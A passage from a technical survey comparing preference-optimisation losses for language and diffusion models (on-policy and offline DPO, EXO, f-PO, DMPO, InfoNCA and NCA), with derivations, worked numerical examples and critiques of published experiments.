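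This result is often relevant to arguments for on-policy DPO, but the faster rate does not apply to plain on-policy sampling. Shi and colleagues group that method with the uniform sampler, from which it differs only in which responses it weights most heavily. In their experiments on the Safe-RLHF dataset, ordinary DPO won 73.3% of comparisons with the reference model after three rounds, on-policy DPO won 78.3% and their mixed sampler won 80.7%. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and judged the results, so these win rates test optimisation cleanly but are poor evidence of what people would prefer.

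A later analysis, *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026), does find a large advantage for plain on-policy DPO. It studies training in rounds, where each round draws new pairs from the latest policy and has them labeled. If the batches are large enough, each round brings the policy closer to the target, which makes the next round's samples more informative about the target. Reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C log(1/ε) labels, where C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target. Any method that learns only from the starting policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² labels in the worst case.

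Kim and colleagues assume that the policy class contains the target, so their theorem concerns speed and not what happens under misspecification. They also assume that new labels come from the true preferences, whereas the on-policy methods of Tajwar and colleagues relied on a reward model trained on old labels. Kim and colleagues also design a sampler that needs only two rounds, by choosing the pairs carefully before training. Coverage is what matters in their theory, and on-policy sampling is one way to improve it.

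### Online and offline DPO compared

Experiments since 2025 have isolated the effect of fresh samples more carefully. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss throughout and varied how often they updated the copy of the model that generates responses: never in the offline runs, and after every training step in the online runs.

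| Training | Math500 accuracy (%) | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4 | 27.3 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 |
| DPO, update every 100 steps | 58.9 | – |
| DPO, update every 10 steps | 57.2 | 81.6 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 |

Fresh samples helped a great deal, but on mathematics, responses from a version of the model up to 100 steps old worked as well as those from the current one. Online DPO and GRPO also gave similar results there despite their different losses, so the source of the responses mattered more than which of the two losses was used.

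In the online and semi-online mathematics runs, the preferred responses did not lose much probability, and adding a term to protect them did not help. The theory of the squeezing effect predicts this if on-policy sampling keeps rejected responses out of very unlikely regions. The policies in these runs still became much less random, which suggests that on-policy training can concentrate a policy even without the squeeze. Lanchantin and colleagues did not see this loss of randomness in offline DPO, but they measured randomness on the training responses, which in the offline case came from the original model.

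Online DPO also beats offline DPO in other fields. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compares the two for predicting the structure of one protein, with equal limits on how many predictions could be scored during training. With 1,000 scored predictions, online DPO reached a mean similarity of 0.708 to the true structure, while offline DPO stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 whatever the limit. In *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026), which trains image generators, online DPO beats offline DPO on all five measures, but online supervised training does worse than offline supervised training. Supervised training only imitates its data, so it does better with the recorded images, which were better than the ones the model generated. DPO also lowers the probability of rejected images, which helps more when they are images the model actually produces.

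But on-policy samples do not always help. Sun, Li and colleagues used the same preference model to label recorded responses from UltraFeedback and responses from the model being trained (*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization-based LM Alignment?*, 2025). The table shows the percentage-point change in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of DPO.

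| Model | Recorded responses | Own responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +3.1 | +9.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, supervised fine-tuning only | +12.7 | +5.6 |
| Phi-2 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

Zephyr gained more from recorded responses at first. In a second round, its own responses added 12.5 points and more recorded ones added 3.0. Sun and colleagues propose that a model first needs varied data to learn what people prefer and later needs high-quality data to refine it. A simpler explanation is that a weak model's own responses rarely include a good one, so choosing between them teaches it little. This qualifies the 2024 finding about rare rewards. On-policy sampling can move a policy to a distant peak when responses get better along the way, but if the policy never produces anything near the peak, recorded responses from a stronger model may be the only way to learn about it.

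The type of task may matter too. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) varies only the source of the data and reports that on-policy data help mainly when answers are objectively right or wrong, with little difference on open-ended tasks. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, found a larger gap on open-ended instructions than on mathematics. The two comparisons differ in more than the task, so the effect of task type remains unclear.

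Taking only the rejected responses from the current policy is also not enough. *InCo-DPO* (2025) describes pairs in which a strong model's response is preferred and the trained model's own response is rejected. These pairs should avoid pushing down unlikely responses, but training on them did worse than training on pairs where both responses came from the trained model. The researchers suspect that always rejecting the model's own responses distorted the preferences, since some of those responses were better than the strong model's.

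### How both accounts can be right

The forward-KL theorem and the mode-seeking argument concern different amounts of negative gradient. In the generalised DPO loss with K sampled responses, w(i) is a response's share of the exponentiated reward and v(i) is its share under the policy. A training step moves the parameters in the direction

Σᵢ (w(i) − v(i)) ∇log π(yᵢ|x).

This pushes down every response whose share under the policy is larger than its share of the reward. With two responses and hard labels, it becomes DPO's update, which pushes one response down as strongly as it pushes the other up.

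As K grows, the v(i) term approaches the average of ∇log π over the policy's own responses. That average is zero because the probabilities always sum to one. The negative gradient therefore disappears in the limit, leaving Σ p(y|x) ∇log π(y|x), where p is the tilted distribution, which is the update for offline reward-weighted regression.

So the limit in which Ji and colleagues find a forward-KL fit is a method that Tajwar and colleagues also classify as mode-covering. They disagree about DPO because Ji and colleagues extend the properties of the limit to pairs, while Tajwar and colleagues look at pairs directly, where the negative gradient is at full strength. In the length experiments, the two methods did behave differently, and DPO moved further towards the reward.

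For ordinary preference data, the path training takes probably matters more than the minimum of the loss, because developers stop training partway. By then, training on other models' responses may have concentrated the policy on a few responses, as a mode-seeking method would. But unless the preference pairs favour those responses, they are the ones most likely under the reference model and need not have high reward.

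## Efficient exact optimization: a reverse-KL fit over sampled responses

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is a reverse-KL fit to the tilted distribution, but it needs fresh samples throughout training and its gradient estimates are noisy. With efficient exact optimization (EXO), Ji and colleagues aim for the same fit without reinforcement learning. The developer samples a few responses to each prompt from the reference model, scores them once, and trains on them with a supervised loss.

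EXO beat DPO by wide margins in the 2024 experiments. But EXO is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples per prompt, and the experiments used two, four or eight. With ordinary preference pairs, EXO differs from DPO mainly in giving very little weight to pairs whose ranking the policy gets badly wrong.

### The loss

For each prompt, EXO has four steps:

1. Sample K responses from the reference model and score each one with a reward model.
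2. Turn the rewards into shares that sum to one: w(i) = exp(r(x, yᵢ)/βᵣ) / Σⱼ exp(r(x, yⱼ)/βᵣ).
3. Turn the policy's log-ratios ℓ(y) into shares in the same way: v(i) = exp(βₚ ℓ(yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(βₚ ℓ(yⱼ)).
4. Adjust the policy to reduce KL(v || w) = Σᵢ v(i) log( v(i)/w(i) ).

The generalised DPO loss compares the same two lists in the other direction, KL(w || v). The gradient shows what the reversal changes. A training step on the EXO loss moves the parameters in the direction

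βₚ Σᵢ v(i) ( a(i) − ā ) ∇log π(yᵢ|x), with a(i) = r(x, yᵢ)/βᵣ − βₚ ℓ(yᵢ).

a(i) is the scaled reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and ā is the average of a over the candidates, weighted by v. This is the policy gradient from reinforcement learning, computed as if the K candidates were the only possible responses. In the generalised DPO loss, w(i) − v(i) replaces v(i)(a(i) − ā).

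In the example with three responses, A, B and C have rewards 1, 2 and 0. Suppose the candidate set contains each of them once, both parts of β are 1, and the policy equals the reference model. EXO gives them weights of 0, 0.333 and −0.333. It leaves A unchanged because A's reward equals the average of the three. The generalised DPO loss gives them weights of −0.089, 0.332 and −0.243. It lowers A because A's share of the exponentiated reward is 0.245, which is less than one third.

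Because v(i) multiplies every term, EXO hardly changes the probability of a response whose share under the policy is tiny, however good the response is. Reverse KL over all responses has the same weakness, as the previous section showed.

### Splitting β between policy and reward

The target depends only on the product β = βₚβᵣ. If the two lists agree on every candidate set, then βₚℓ(y) equals r(x, y)/βᵣ plus a constant, so ℓ(y) equals r(x, y)/β plus a constant, and the policy is the tilted distribution. DPO sets βₚ = β and βᵣ = 1, while PPO sets βₚ = 1 and βᵣ = β.

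The split can matter when the policy cannot reach the target or training stops early. Ji and colleagues held β at 0.05 and trained dialogue models with four different splits. The table shows how often each model's responses beat the preferred responses in the dataset.

| βₚ | βᵣ | Win rate, reward model as judge (%) | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 | 88.4 | 57.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 88.0 | 59.5 |
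| 0.5 | 0.1 | 87.2 | 60.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 84.8 | 52.0 |

They recommend the third row and used it for their main experiments with a reward model. Even with unlimited samples, EXO follows the gradient of the ordinary RLHF objective only in the fourth row. In the other rows, it fits the renormalised mixture π^βₚ π₀^(1−βₚ) to the target, rather than fitting the policy that generates the responses. The fourth row, which is closest to the "exact" claim, had the lowest GPT-4 win rate, although the differences among the other three are too small to mean much.

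### What "exact" covers

Theorem 3.2 in the EXO paper states that as K goes to infinity, the gradient of the EXO loss approaches the gradient of the reverse KL from the policy (or the mixture, if βₚ is not 1) to the target. This is also the gradient of the matching RLHF objective, apart from its sign and a factor of 1/βᵣ. The proof uses the same two averages as the forward-KL theorem for DPO. With βₚ = 1, the share v(i) approaches π(yᵢ|x) / (K π₀(yᵢ|x)), and the loss approaches

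Σ π₀(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) · log( π(y|x)/p(y|x) ) = KL(π || p).

Weighting samples from the reference model by the ratio π/π₀ makes them usable in place of samples from the policy, a technique called importance sampling. The result holds throughout training and for any policy, including one that cannot represent the target.

With few candidates, EXO's minimum can be far from the reverse-KL fit. The earlier one-parameter policy gives A, B and C probabilities proportional to e^(−φ), e^φ and 1. For this policy, the table shows the φ that minimises each loss when the candidates come from the reference model and β = 1.

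| Candidates per prompt | EXO | Generalised DPO loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.426 |
| 4 | 0.672 | 0.567 |
| No limit | 0.995 | 0.678 |

At every K, EXO moves further from the reference model than the generalised DPO loss does. But with four candidates, as in most of the reward-model experiments, EXO's minimum almost coincides with the forward-KL fit. Increasing K from 4 to infinity moves this minimum about three times as much as switching the direction of the KL does at K = 4. The sizes of these gaps are specific to a one-parameter policy, but in general, normalising over a handful of samples biases the estimate of the divergence, and only a larger K removes the bias.

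Importance sampling also gets worse as the policy moves away from the reference model. Suppose training has led the policy to favour bad responses that the reference model rarely produces. A true reverse-KL fit would penalise them heavily, and reinforcement learning would sample and score them often, but EXO would almost never include them in its comparison.

Theorem 3.2 gives no rate at which the error shrinks as K grows, so it provides no guarantee for finite data. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) proves a bound that does, with high probability, for the policy that minimises its reverse-KL objective. The paper derives this objective from its own model of how preferences arise, and RLHF is a limiting case of it.

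### Two responses and smoothed labels

Most preference datasets contain two responses to each prompt and a label showing which was preferred. For these, Ji and colleagues set the preferred response's target share to 1 − ε and the rejected one's to ε, with ε = 0.001. Some smoothing is necessary because the policy gives both responses a positive share, so a target share of zero for the rejected response would make the reverse KL infinite.

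Let h be the scaled margin, βₚ times the difference between the log-ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. The losses for one pair are

EXO: σ(h) log( σ(h)/(1−ε) ) + σ(−h) log( σ(−h)/ε ),

DPO with the same smoothing: −(1−ε) log σ(h) − ε log σ(−h).

Their derivatives with respect to h are

EXO: σ(h) σ(−h) (h − h*), where h* = log((1−ε)/ε),

DPO: σ(h) − (1−ε).

Both are zero at h = h*, which is about 6.9 for ε = 0.001. Reversing the divergence therefore leaves the best margin for the pair unchanged and changes only the size of the loss gradient at other margins.

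| Scaled margin h | Gradient size, EXO | Gradient size, smoothed DPO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.08 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 1.73 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 6.9 | 0 | 0 |

EXO's gradient is largest when the margin is near zero, where every pair starts. Below a margin of about −2.1, DPO's gradient is larger, and at −5 it is more than twelve times as large. DPO's loss keeps growing as the policy ranks the pair worse, while EXO's levels off at about 6.9.

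The reason is the same as for rare responses. Apart from a constant, the EXO loss is h* times the rejected response's share, minus the entropy of the two shares. This is the negative of the RLHF objective when there are only two possible responses and one has a reward 6.9 higher than the other. A policy that almost never picks the better response learns little from either objective.

Ignoring such pairs helps if their labels are wrong but hurts if they are right. This may not happen often, because at βₚ = 0.5 a scaled margin of −5 means that training has reduced the preferred response's probability, relative to the rejected one's, by a factor of about 22,000 from its value under the reference model. For margins between 0 and 3, EXO's gradient is between 3.5 and 4.4 times DPO's. The Adam optimiser, used in these experiments, rescales updates and cancels most of such a constant factor. The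 two losses should therefore train almost identically on pairs that the policy already ranks correctly, and any large difference in results must come from the misranked pairs.

The smoothing also gives EXO a finite optimum when each pair has only one preference label, which ordinary DPO lacks. But the developer's choice of ε determines where that optimum is. With ε = 0.001 and βₚ = 0.5, the loss is lowest when the policy has multiplied the preferred response's odds against the rejected one by about a million, regardless of how much better the preferred response was.

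Collecting more verdicts does not fix this. If 80% of judges prefer the first response and the dataset records many verdicts, all smoothed in the same way, EXO's average gradient is zero at log-odds of (0.8 − 0.2) × 6.9, or about 4.1, which makes the policy's share for the first response 98.4%. Smoothed DPO converges to log-odds of 1.38 and a share of 79.9%, very close to the true 80%. With a flexible policy and unlimited preference data, DPO would reach the tilted distribution, but pairwise EXO with fixed smoothing would not.

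*Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to pairwise EXO and its relatives. It proposes a family of losses that weight pairs differently from DPO but keep DPO's target. EXO can also avoid the problem if a reward model supplies w for each pair, because the smoothing then reflects how close the two responses are.

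### The 2024 experiments

On the film-review task from the DPO paper, again with GPT-2 large, Ji and colleagues plotted the true reward of successive checkpoints against their KL from the reference model. EXO reached a higher reward than DPO at the same KL, whether it learned from preference pairs or from a reward model. Increasing the number of candidates from four to eight changed EXO's curve only slightly, which they interpret as convergence. Reward and KL from the reference are the two terms of the RLHF objective, so this test favours methods that fit the target in the reverse-KL sense. The test is fair to EXO's claim, but it would not show whether EXO had dropped good responses.

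Two further tasks, summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and helpful dialogue (the Anthropic-HH dataset), used Pythia-2.8B and human preferences. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 chose the model's response over the preferred response in the dataset.

| Method | Learns from | TL;DR | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Preference pairs | 30.5 | 37.0 |
| EXO | Preference pairs | 55.0 | 51.0 |
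| Generalised DPO, K = 4 | Reward model | 41.0 | 49.0 |
| EXO, K = 4 | Reward model | 64.0 | 60.0 |
| PPO | Reward model | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| Best of 128 samples | Reward model | 60.0 | 63.0 |

Each figure comes from one response to each of 100 prompts. GPT-4 judged each comparison twice, with the order of the responses swapped. A win rate on 100 prompts has a standard error of up to 5 points, so EXO's lead over DPO on TL;DR is far too large to be chance. Its leads on dialogue with a reward model, 11 points over DPO and 8 over PPO, are less certain. Best-of-128 needs no training but is slow, since it generates 128 responses from the original model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

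For instruction following, the researchers trained ChatGLM2-6B, the largest model they tested, with 83,000 human-labelled pairs and 49,000 prompts. EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 points when GPT-4 was the judge, and by 5 points when three people judged each comparison.

The main weakness of these comparisons is how the researchers chose the settings. DPO and EXO shared a learning rate, a batch size and values of β, which is fair in that neither had an advantage in computing budget. However, the search that justified βₚ = 0.5 and βᵣ = 0.1 varied them only for EXO, so DPO ran at settings that suited EXO. For PPO, the researchers ran 15 rounds of tuning on the film reviews and ten in total across the human-preference datasets, but they do not list β among the settings they tuned. The code's default β was 0.1, while EXO with a reward model used 0.05, so PPO and EXO may have had different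 targets.

Label smoothing is a smaller confound. EXO was trained on smoothed labels and DPO on hard ones, but an ε of 0.001 hardly changes DPO's gradient until the margin is large. DPO with the same smoothing is a missing control, but it would probably have scored about the same.

A later comparison suggests that the original DPO baseline was weak. Kim, Bae and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, following the DPO paper's setup and giving every method the same starting model, β, learning rate and batch size. Pairwise EXO won 49.5% of comparisons with the preferred responses, close to its original 51.0%, while DPO won 48.5%, up from 37.0%. Against the starting model, DPO was slightly ahead, at 71.5% to 70.5%. The two sets of results are not directly comparable, because this comparison used single-turn dialogue and the original used multi-turn dialogue. Even so, the gap between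 EXO and DPO in comparisons with the preferred responses shrank from 14 points to one, as expected from the gradient comparison if few pairs are badly misranked.

In the rerun, EXO's responses did have lower entropy than DPO's (2.32 against 2.80), which may also explain part of the original gap. Ji and colleagues sampled from every policy at a temperature of 0.8 on these tasks, and a policy that spreads its probability widely produces more poor responses at that temperature. Kim, Bae and colleagues found that lower temperatures improved win rates on summarisation, so a developer could recover some of the quality by sampling from a DPO policy at a lower temperature.

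None of these experiments isolates the effect of the divergence's direction at large K, where Theorem 3.2 applies. The pairwise results compare two ways of weighting the same pairs. The four-candidate results are closer to the theory, and in them EXO led generalised DPO by 23 points on summaries and 11 on dialogue. Both methods used the same rewards and candidate responses in those runs, so the four-candidate results are the better evidence that reversing the divergence helps, at least at EXO's preferred settings.

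### Other divergences: f-PO

Han and colleagues generalise EXO by replacing the reverse KL with any *f-divergence*, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. In f-PO, the loss over a candidate set is

Σᵢ w(i) f( v(i)/w(i) ),

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(t) = t log t gives EXO, and choosing f(t) = −log t gives the generalised DPO loss. Other choices give the Jensen–Shannon divergence, or Jeffrey's divergence, which is the sum of the two KLs. For preference pairs, f-PO uses the same smoothed labels as EXO, so every member of the family has the same best margin for a single pair and inherits the same error when judges disagree.

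One member, the α-divergence, moves continuously from EXO to DPO as α goes from 0 to 1. For a smoothed pair, the size of its gradient is

σ(h) σ(−h) | (σ(−h)/ε)^(−α) − (σ(h)/(1−ε))^(−α) | / α.

At α = 0.1, pairs with margins of −5, 0 and 3 get weights of 0.08, 1.34 and 0.15, much closer to EXO than to DPO. At α = 0.5, the weights are 0.16, 0.68 and 0.08. When Han and colleagues varied α with Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic-HH, 0.1 had the highest win rate. In that test, adding a little of DPO's weighting to pure reverse KL raised the win rate, but the loss at α = 0.1 still gave badly misranked pairs very little weight.

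They took the scores for DPO, EXO and PPO from the EXO paper, so their comparison with those methods is not an independent check on the DPO baseline. For their larger benchmarks, they also replaced the log-ratio with the policy's log-probability divided by the response's length, minus a fixed margin. That version has no reference model, so its scores provide little evidence of how closely a policy fits the tilted distribution.

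### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. The probability of a finished image is hard to compute, so EXO's loss needs a substitute for the log-ratio. *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment* (DMPO) uses the one from Diffusion-DPO, an earlier adaptation of DPO. Training adds noise to an image and measures how much more accurately the trained model predicts that noise than the reference model does. DMPO subtracts the improvement on the rejected image from the improvement on the preferred one, multiplies the difference by β, and uses the result as the scaled margin in EXO's smoothed loss for pairs.

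The derivation starts with a margin averaged over all the denoising steps, but training uses one step at a time. The paper justifies this with Jensen's inequality, which shows that the average of the one-step losses is an upper bound on the original loss if the loss is convex in the margin. EXO's loss is convex only in an interval, which runs from about −0.41 to 5.6 when ε = 0.01, the value used for two of the three models. The paper argues that margins stay in this interval because they start near zero and rise towards the optimum at 4.6. However, the inequality requires every one-step margin to be in the interval, and the margin for a given image and noise level can easily be negative even if the average is positive.

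DMPO's theorem, like EXO's, equates the method's gradient with that of RLHF in the limit of many samples from the reference model, and it also assumes β = 1. Training, however, used pairs of images generated by other models and values of β between 100 and 6,000. The theorem does not cover those values, though they are not comparable with β for language models because they absorb the number of denoising steps.

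In a toy problem, 60% of the preferred points came from one cluster and 40% from another. Diffusion-DPO spread its samples fairly evenly, while DMPO concentrated them on the larger cluster. The paper presents DMPO's result as better alignment, although it neglects the cluster that held 40% of the preferred data.

For real images, the researchers trained three versions of Stable Diffusion on preference pairs. The two older versions used the Pick-a-Pic dataset, which has about 850,000 pairs. The table shows average ImageReward scores on Pick-a-Pic prompts. ImageReward is a model trained to predict human preferences between images.

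| Base model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | −0.148 | 0.495 | 0.075 | 0.542 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.511 | 0.583 | 0.758 | 0.856 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.979 | – | 1.224 | 1.246 |

DMPO scored highest with all three models, and people also preferred its images in a study of 100 prompts with the oldest model. But supervised fine-tuning on the preferred images, which is a forward-KL fit, achieved more than 90% of DMPO's gain on that model, so mean-seeking behaviour cannot be the main reason Diffusion-DPO did so badly there. DMPO's lead over DPO falls from 0.47 to 0.10 to 0.02 as the base model gets stronger. Misspecification could explain this pattern if stronger models can match their targets more closely. Weaker baselines could also explain it, because the researchers used published Diffusion-DPO checkpoints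 for the two older models but selected the best DMPO model from their own training runs.

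## Classifying sampled responses: InfoNCA and NCA

EXO turns the rewards and the policy's log-ratios into two lists of shares over the same candidates and matches the lists by reverse KL. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) matches the same two lists by forward KL and derives its losses from classification. InfoNCA trains the policy to identify which of K responses came from the tilted distribution. NCA trains the policy to tell whether a single response came from the tilted distribution or from the reference model.

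InfoNCA determines the differences between the candidates' log-ratios but not their overall level, so the best response can lose probability, as it can under DPO. NCA also determines the level. In the 2024 experiments, NCA did much better than DPO on mathematics and coding, partly because DPO made some of the models worse. But NCA sets the level from a handful of responses, and in practice those responses came from other models.

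### Noise-contrastive estimation

Both losses come from noise-contrastive estimation, a method for fitting models whose partition function can't be computed. Maximum likelihood can't learn this normalizing constant as a parameter, because changing the constant can raise the likelihood without limit. *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics* (Gutmann and Hyvärinen, 2012) avoids the problem by using logistic regression to distinguish real data from artificial noise drawn from a known distribution.

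Suppose there is as much noise as data, and a point u has probability p(u) under the data distribution and n(u) under the noise. The best possible classifier says that u is real with probability

p(u) / (p(u) + n(u)) = σ( log( p(u)/n(u) ) ).

The classifier gives a point that is three times as likely under the data as under the noise a 75% probability of coming from the data. Its score is therefore the log of the ratio p/n, and anyone who knows n can recover p from it, including the normalizing constant.

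The noise must be able to produce everything the data contain. It should also resemble the data, since a classifier that can separate the two by a simple feature learns little else. More noise samples make the estimate more accurate. If the model is normalised and the noise has the same distribution as the data, the mean squared error is twice that of maximum likelihood when there are as many noise samples as data samples, and 1.1 times when there are ten times as many.

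In preference training, the tilted distribution p serves as the data distribution and the reference model π₀ as the noise distribution. The reference model is suitable as noise because developers can sample from it and compute its probabilities. They cannot sample from p, but the ratio p/π₀ equals the exponentiated reward divided by the partition function. Chen and colleagues therefore draw every response from the reference model and use the rewards to weight the responses as if some had come from p.

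### InfoNCA

Suppose that one of K responses came from p, the rest came from π₀, and the position of the odd one out is random. If it is response i, the probability of the whole set is

p(yᵢ) × (product of π₀(yⱼ) over the other responses) = ( p(yᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ) ) × (product of π₀(yⱼ) over all K).

The last product is the same for every i, so by Bayes' rule, the probability that response i came from p is its ratio p/π₀ divided by the sum of all K ratios. The partition function cancels, leaving EXO's w(i), a softmax of the scaled rewards r/βᵣ. The policy's prediction is v(i), a softmax of the implicit rewards s(y) = βₚℓ(y), where ℓ is the log-ratio.

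InfoNCA minimises the cross-entropy −Σ w(i) log v(i). This is the generalised DPO loss with EXO's separate coefficients, βᵣ for the rewards and βₚ for the policy, which Chen and colleagues write as α and β. With βₚ = 1, the loss approaches a forward-KL fit as the number of sampled responses K grows. In general, the product βₚβᵣ determines the target distribution.

With two responses, as the reward temperature βᵣ goes to zero, the soft labels become 1 and 0 and the InfoNCA loss becomes the DPO loss. This limit describes data in which each pair is judged once. If each pair is judged many times under the Bradley–Terry model, the average judgment is a soft label, and DPO is InfoNCA with K = 2 and βᵣ = 1.

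Another way to extend DPO to more than two responses is the Plackett–Luce model of rankings. In that model a judge picks the best of K responses, then the best of those left, and so on, so the probability of a ranking is a product of K − 1 softmaxes. InfoNCA uses only one softmax. As βᵣ goes to zero, it keeps only the judge's first pick and ignores the order of the other responses. At larger βᵣ it uses the sizes of the rewards, which a ranking does not include. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 give the same ranking as rewards of 9, 1 and 0, but at βᵣ = 1 the soft label of the best response is 0.67 for the first set and above 0.999 for the second.

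### NCA

NCA applies the original two-way classification to single responses. Over K responses from the reference model, its loss is

−Σᵢ [ w(i) log σ(s(yᵢ)) + (1/K) log σ(−s(yᵢ)) ].

The first term raises a response's implicit reward and the second lowers it. They balance when w(i) σ(−s) = σ(s)/K, which gives s(yᵢ) = log(K w(i)). The table shows four candidates with scaled rewards r/βᵣ of 2, 1, 0 and 0.

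| Scaled reward | Soft label w | Implicit reward, InfoNCA optimum | Implicit reward, NCA optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.610 | 2 + c | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.225 | 1 + c | −0.11 |
| 0 | 0.083 | c | −1.11 |
| 0 | 0.083 | c | −1.11 |

The constant c can take any value. With c = −5, the implicit rewards are −3, −4, −5 and −5, and at βₚ = 1 the best response has a twentieth of its reference probability. InfoNCA's gradient is zero at this point, but NCA would push all four responses up, with weights of 0.57, 0.22, 0.08 and 0.08.

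NCA's optimum for the best candidate is never negative, because the largest of K shares is at least 1/K, which makes log(K w) at least zero. If training lowers that response below its reference probability, the loss on it rises and its own gradient pushes its probability back up. Updates on other responses can still lower its probability through shared parameters, so NCA doesn't guarantee that it stays at or above the reference level.

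At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference model, InfoNCA's gradient weights each response by w(i) − 1/K and NCA's by exactly half that. The gradients differ by more than this constant factor only once the log-ratios have changed.

For a preference pair with a hard label, the NCA loss becomes

−log σ(s(preferred)) − ½ log σ(−s(preferred)) − ½ log σ(−s(rejected)).

The preferred response now has a finite optimum at s = log 2, where its probability is about a thousand times its reference probability if βₚ = 0.1. The rejected response has no finite optimum, so its implicit reward can keep falling indefinitely. The first term prevents the preferred response's probability from collapsing, while the second and third terms push both responses down. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* incorrectly credits the second and third terms with preventing the collapse.

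NCA does not minimize KL in either direction. In the one-parameter example from the earlier sections, the forward-KL fit is φ = 0.678 and the reverse-KL fit is φ = 0.995. With unlimited candidates, InfoNCA converges to 0.678, while NCA converges to 0.586, which is nearer to the reference model. This happens because NCA uses equal amounts of "data" and "noise", whereas Gutmann and Hyvärinen's method approaches maximum likelihood, which is a forward-KL fit, only as the noise comes to outnumber the data.

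### What four borrowed responses can estimate

Chen and colleagues prove that both losses lead a fully flexible policy to the tilted distribution. The proofs assume that the responses come from the reference model and that the partition function is exact, but in practice the loss replaces the partition function with an average over the K candidates.

Estimating the partition function changes only how much weight InfoNCA gives each candidate set. The weights don't affect the result if the policy is flexible enough to match every set, but they do if it isn't. In the one-parameter example, using pairs with an exact partition function would give φ = 0.58, which is closer to the forward-KL fit than the 0.43 that the estimate gives.

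NCA is more sensitive than InfoNCA to the number of candidates per prompt. Suppose that a tenth of the reference model's responses have a reward of 2, the rest have a reward of 0, and βᵣ = βₚ = 1. The tilted distribution gives the good responses 45% of the probability. NCA with four candidates gives them 25%, even with unlimited sets of four to train on and a policy that can represent any distribution. The good responses raise the average they are measured against, so NCA learns a gap of 1.12 between good and bad responses, while InfoNCA would learn the full gap of 2. NCA also caps the implicit reward at log K, or 1.39 for four candidates, however good a response is.

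*Noise Contrastive Estimation and Negative Sampling for Conditional Models* (Ma and Collins, 2018) points to another weakness of NCA. The paper covers models with a separate partition function for every input, as language models have for every prompt. For these models, the multi-way loss recovers the right distribution with any number of noise samples, but the two-way loss does so only if the model's scores can absorb the partition function.

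This is harmless at βₚ = 1, because a policy's probabilities always add up to one and the log-ratio is already normalised, but it is not harmless at smaller values. In the three-response example with βᵣ = 1 and βₚ = 0.5, NCA's optimum would require response B to have a probability of 1.33. The best available policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.155, 0.822 and 0.023, while the tilted distribution gives them 0.117, 0.867 and 0.016. Chen and colleagues trained with βₚ of 0.01 and 0.1, so their theorem for NCA does not cover their runs. The restriction may rarely matter for long recorded responses, because their initial probabilities are so small that they can increase many times over without exceeding one.

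The sampling assumption fails outright on the main dataset, UltraFeedback. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built it by collecting four responses to each of about 64,000 prompts. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool of 17, ranging from GPT-4 to Pythia-12B, and gave each a different instruction about how to behave. The pool did not include Mistral-7B, the model that Chen and colleagues trained. Cui and colleagues wanted variety, which is sensible for training a reward model, but the resulting responses are not samples from any single reference model.

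For a flexible policy, InfoNCA's gaps between log-ratios are correct whichever model wrote the responses, but whether NCA's level is correct depends on that model. Suppose the four responses have rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 7, and nearly all of the reference model's own responses would score 5. With both temperatures at 1, the tilted distribution raises the probability of all four, with log-ratios near 4, 3, 2 and 2. NCA raises only the best one, since its optimum is the same as in the table above. The "absolute likelihood" described by Chen and colleagues is therefore relative to the average of the candidate set, and it is absolute only if that set represents the reference model.

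### Results on UltraFeedback

Chen and colleagues trained Mistral-7B for one pass through UltraFeedback, which has four responses to each prompt, all scored by GPT-4. DPO used the top-scoring response and one of the others, while InfoNCA and NCA used all four. Two further DPO runs also used all four. One paired the best response with each of the others, and the other used every possible pair. GPT-4 also judged the trained models' responses on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, two sets of general prompts, and people compared some of the models with DPO.

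| Method | Responses per prompt | MT-Bench score (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Human win rate against DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 6.45 | 85.2 | – |
| DPO | 2 | 7.34 | 90.6 | – |
| DPO, best against each other | 4 | 7.22 | 91.6 | 58.1 |
| DPO, all six pairs | 4 | 7.38 | 90.3 | 48.1 |
| InfoNCA | 4 | 7.63 | 92.4 | 56.9 |
| NCA | 4 | 7.52 | 90.3 | 59.4 |

InfoNCA came first on both automatic benchmarks and NCA came first in human evaluation, but the margins are small. Using more than two responses per prompt accounts for most of InfoNCA's lead. It scored 7.38 on MT-Bench with two responses, about the same as DPO, and 7.59 with three.

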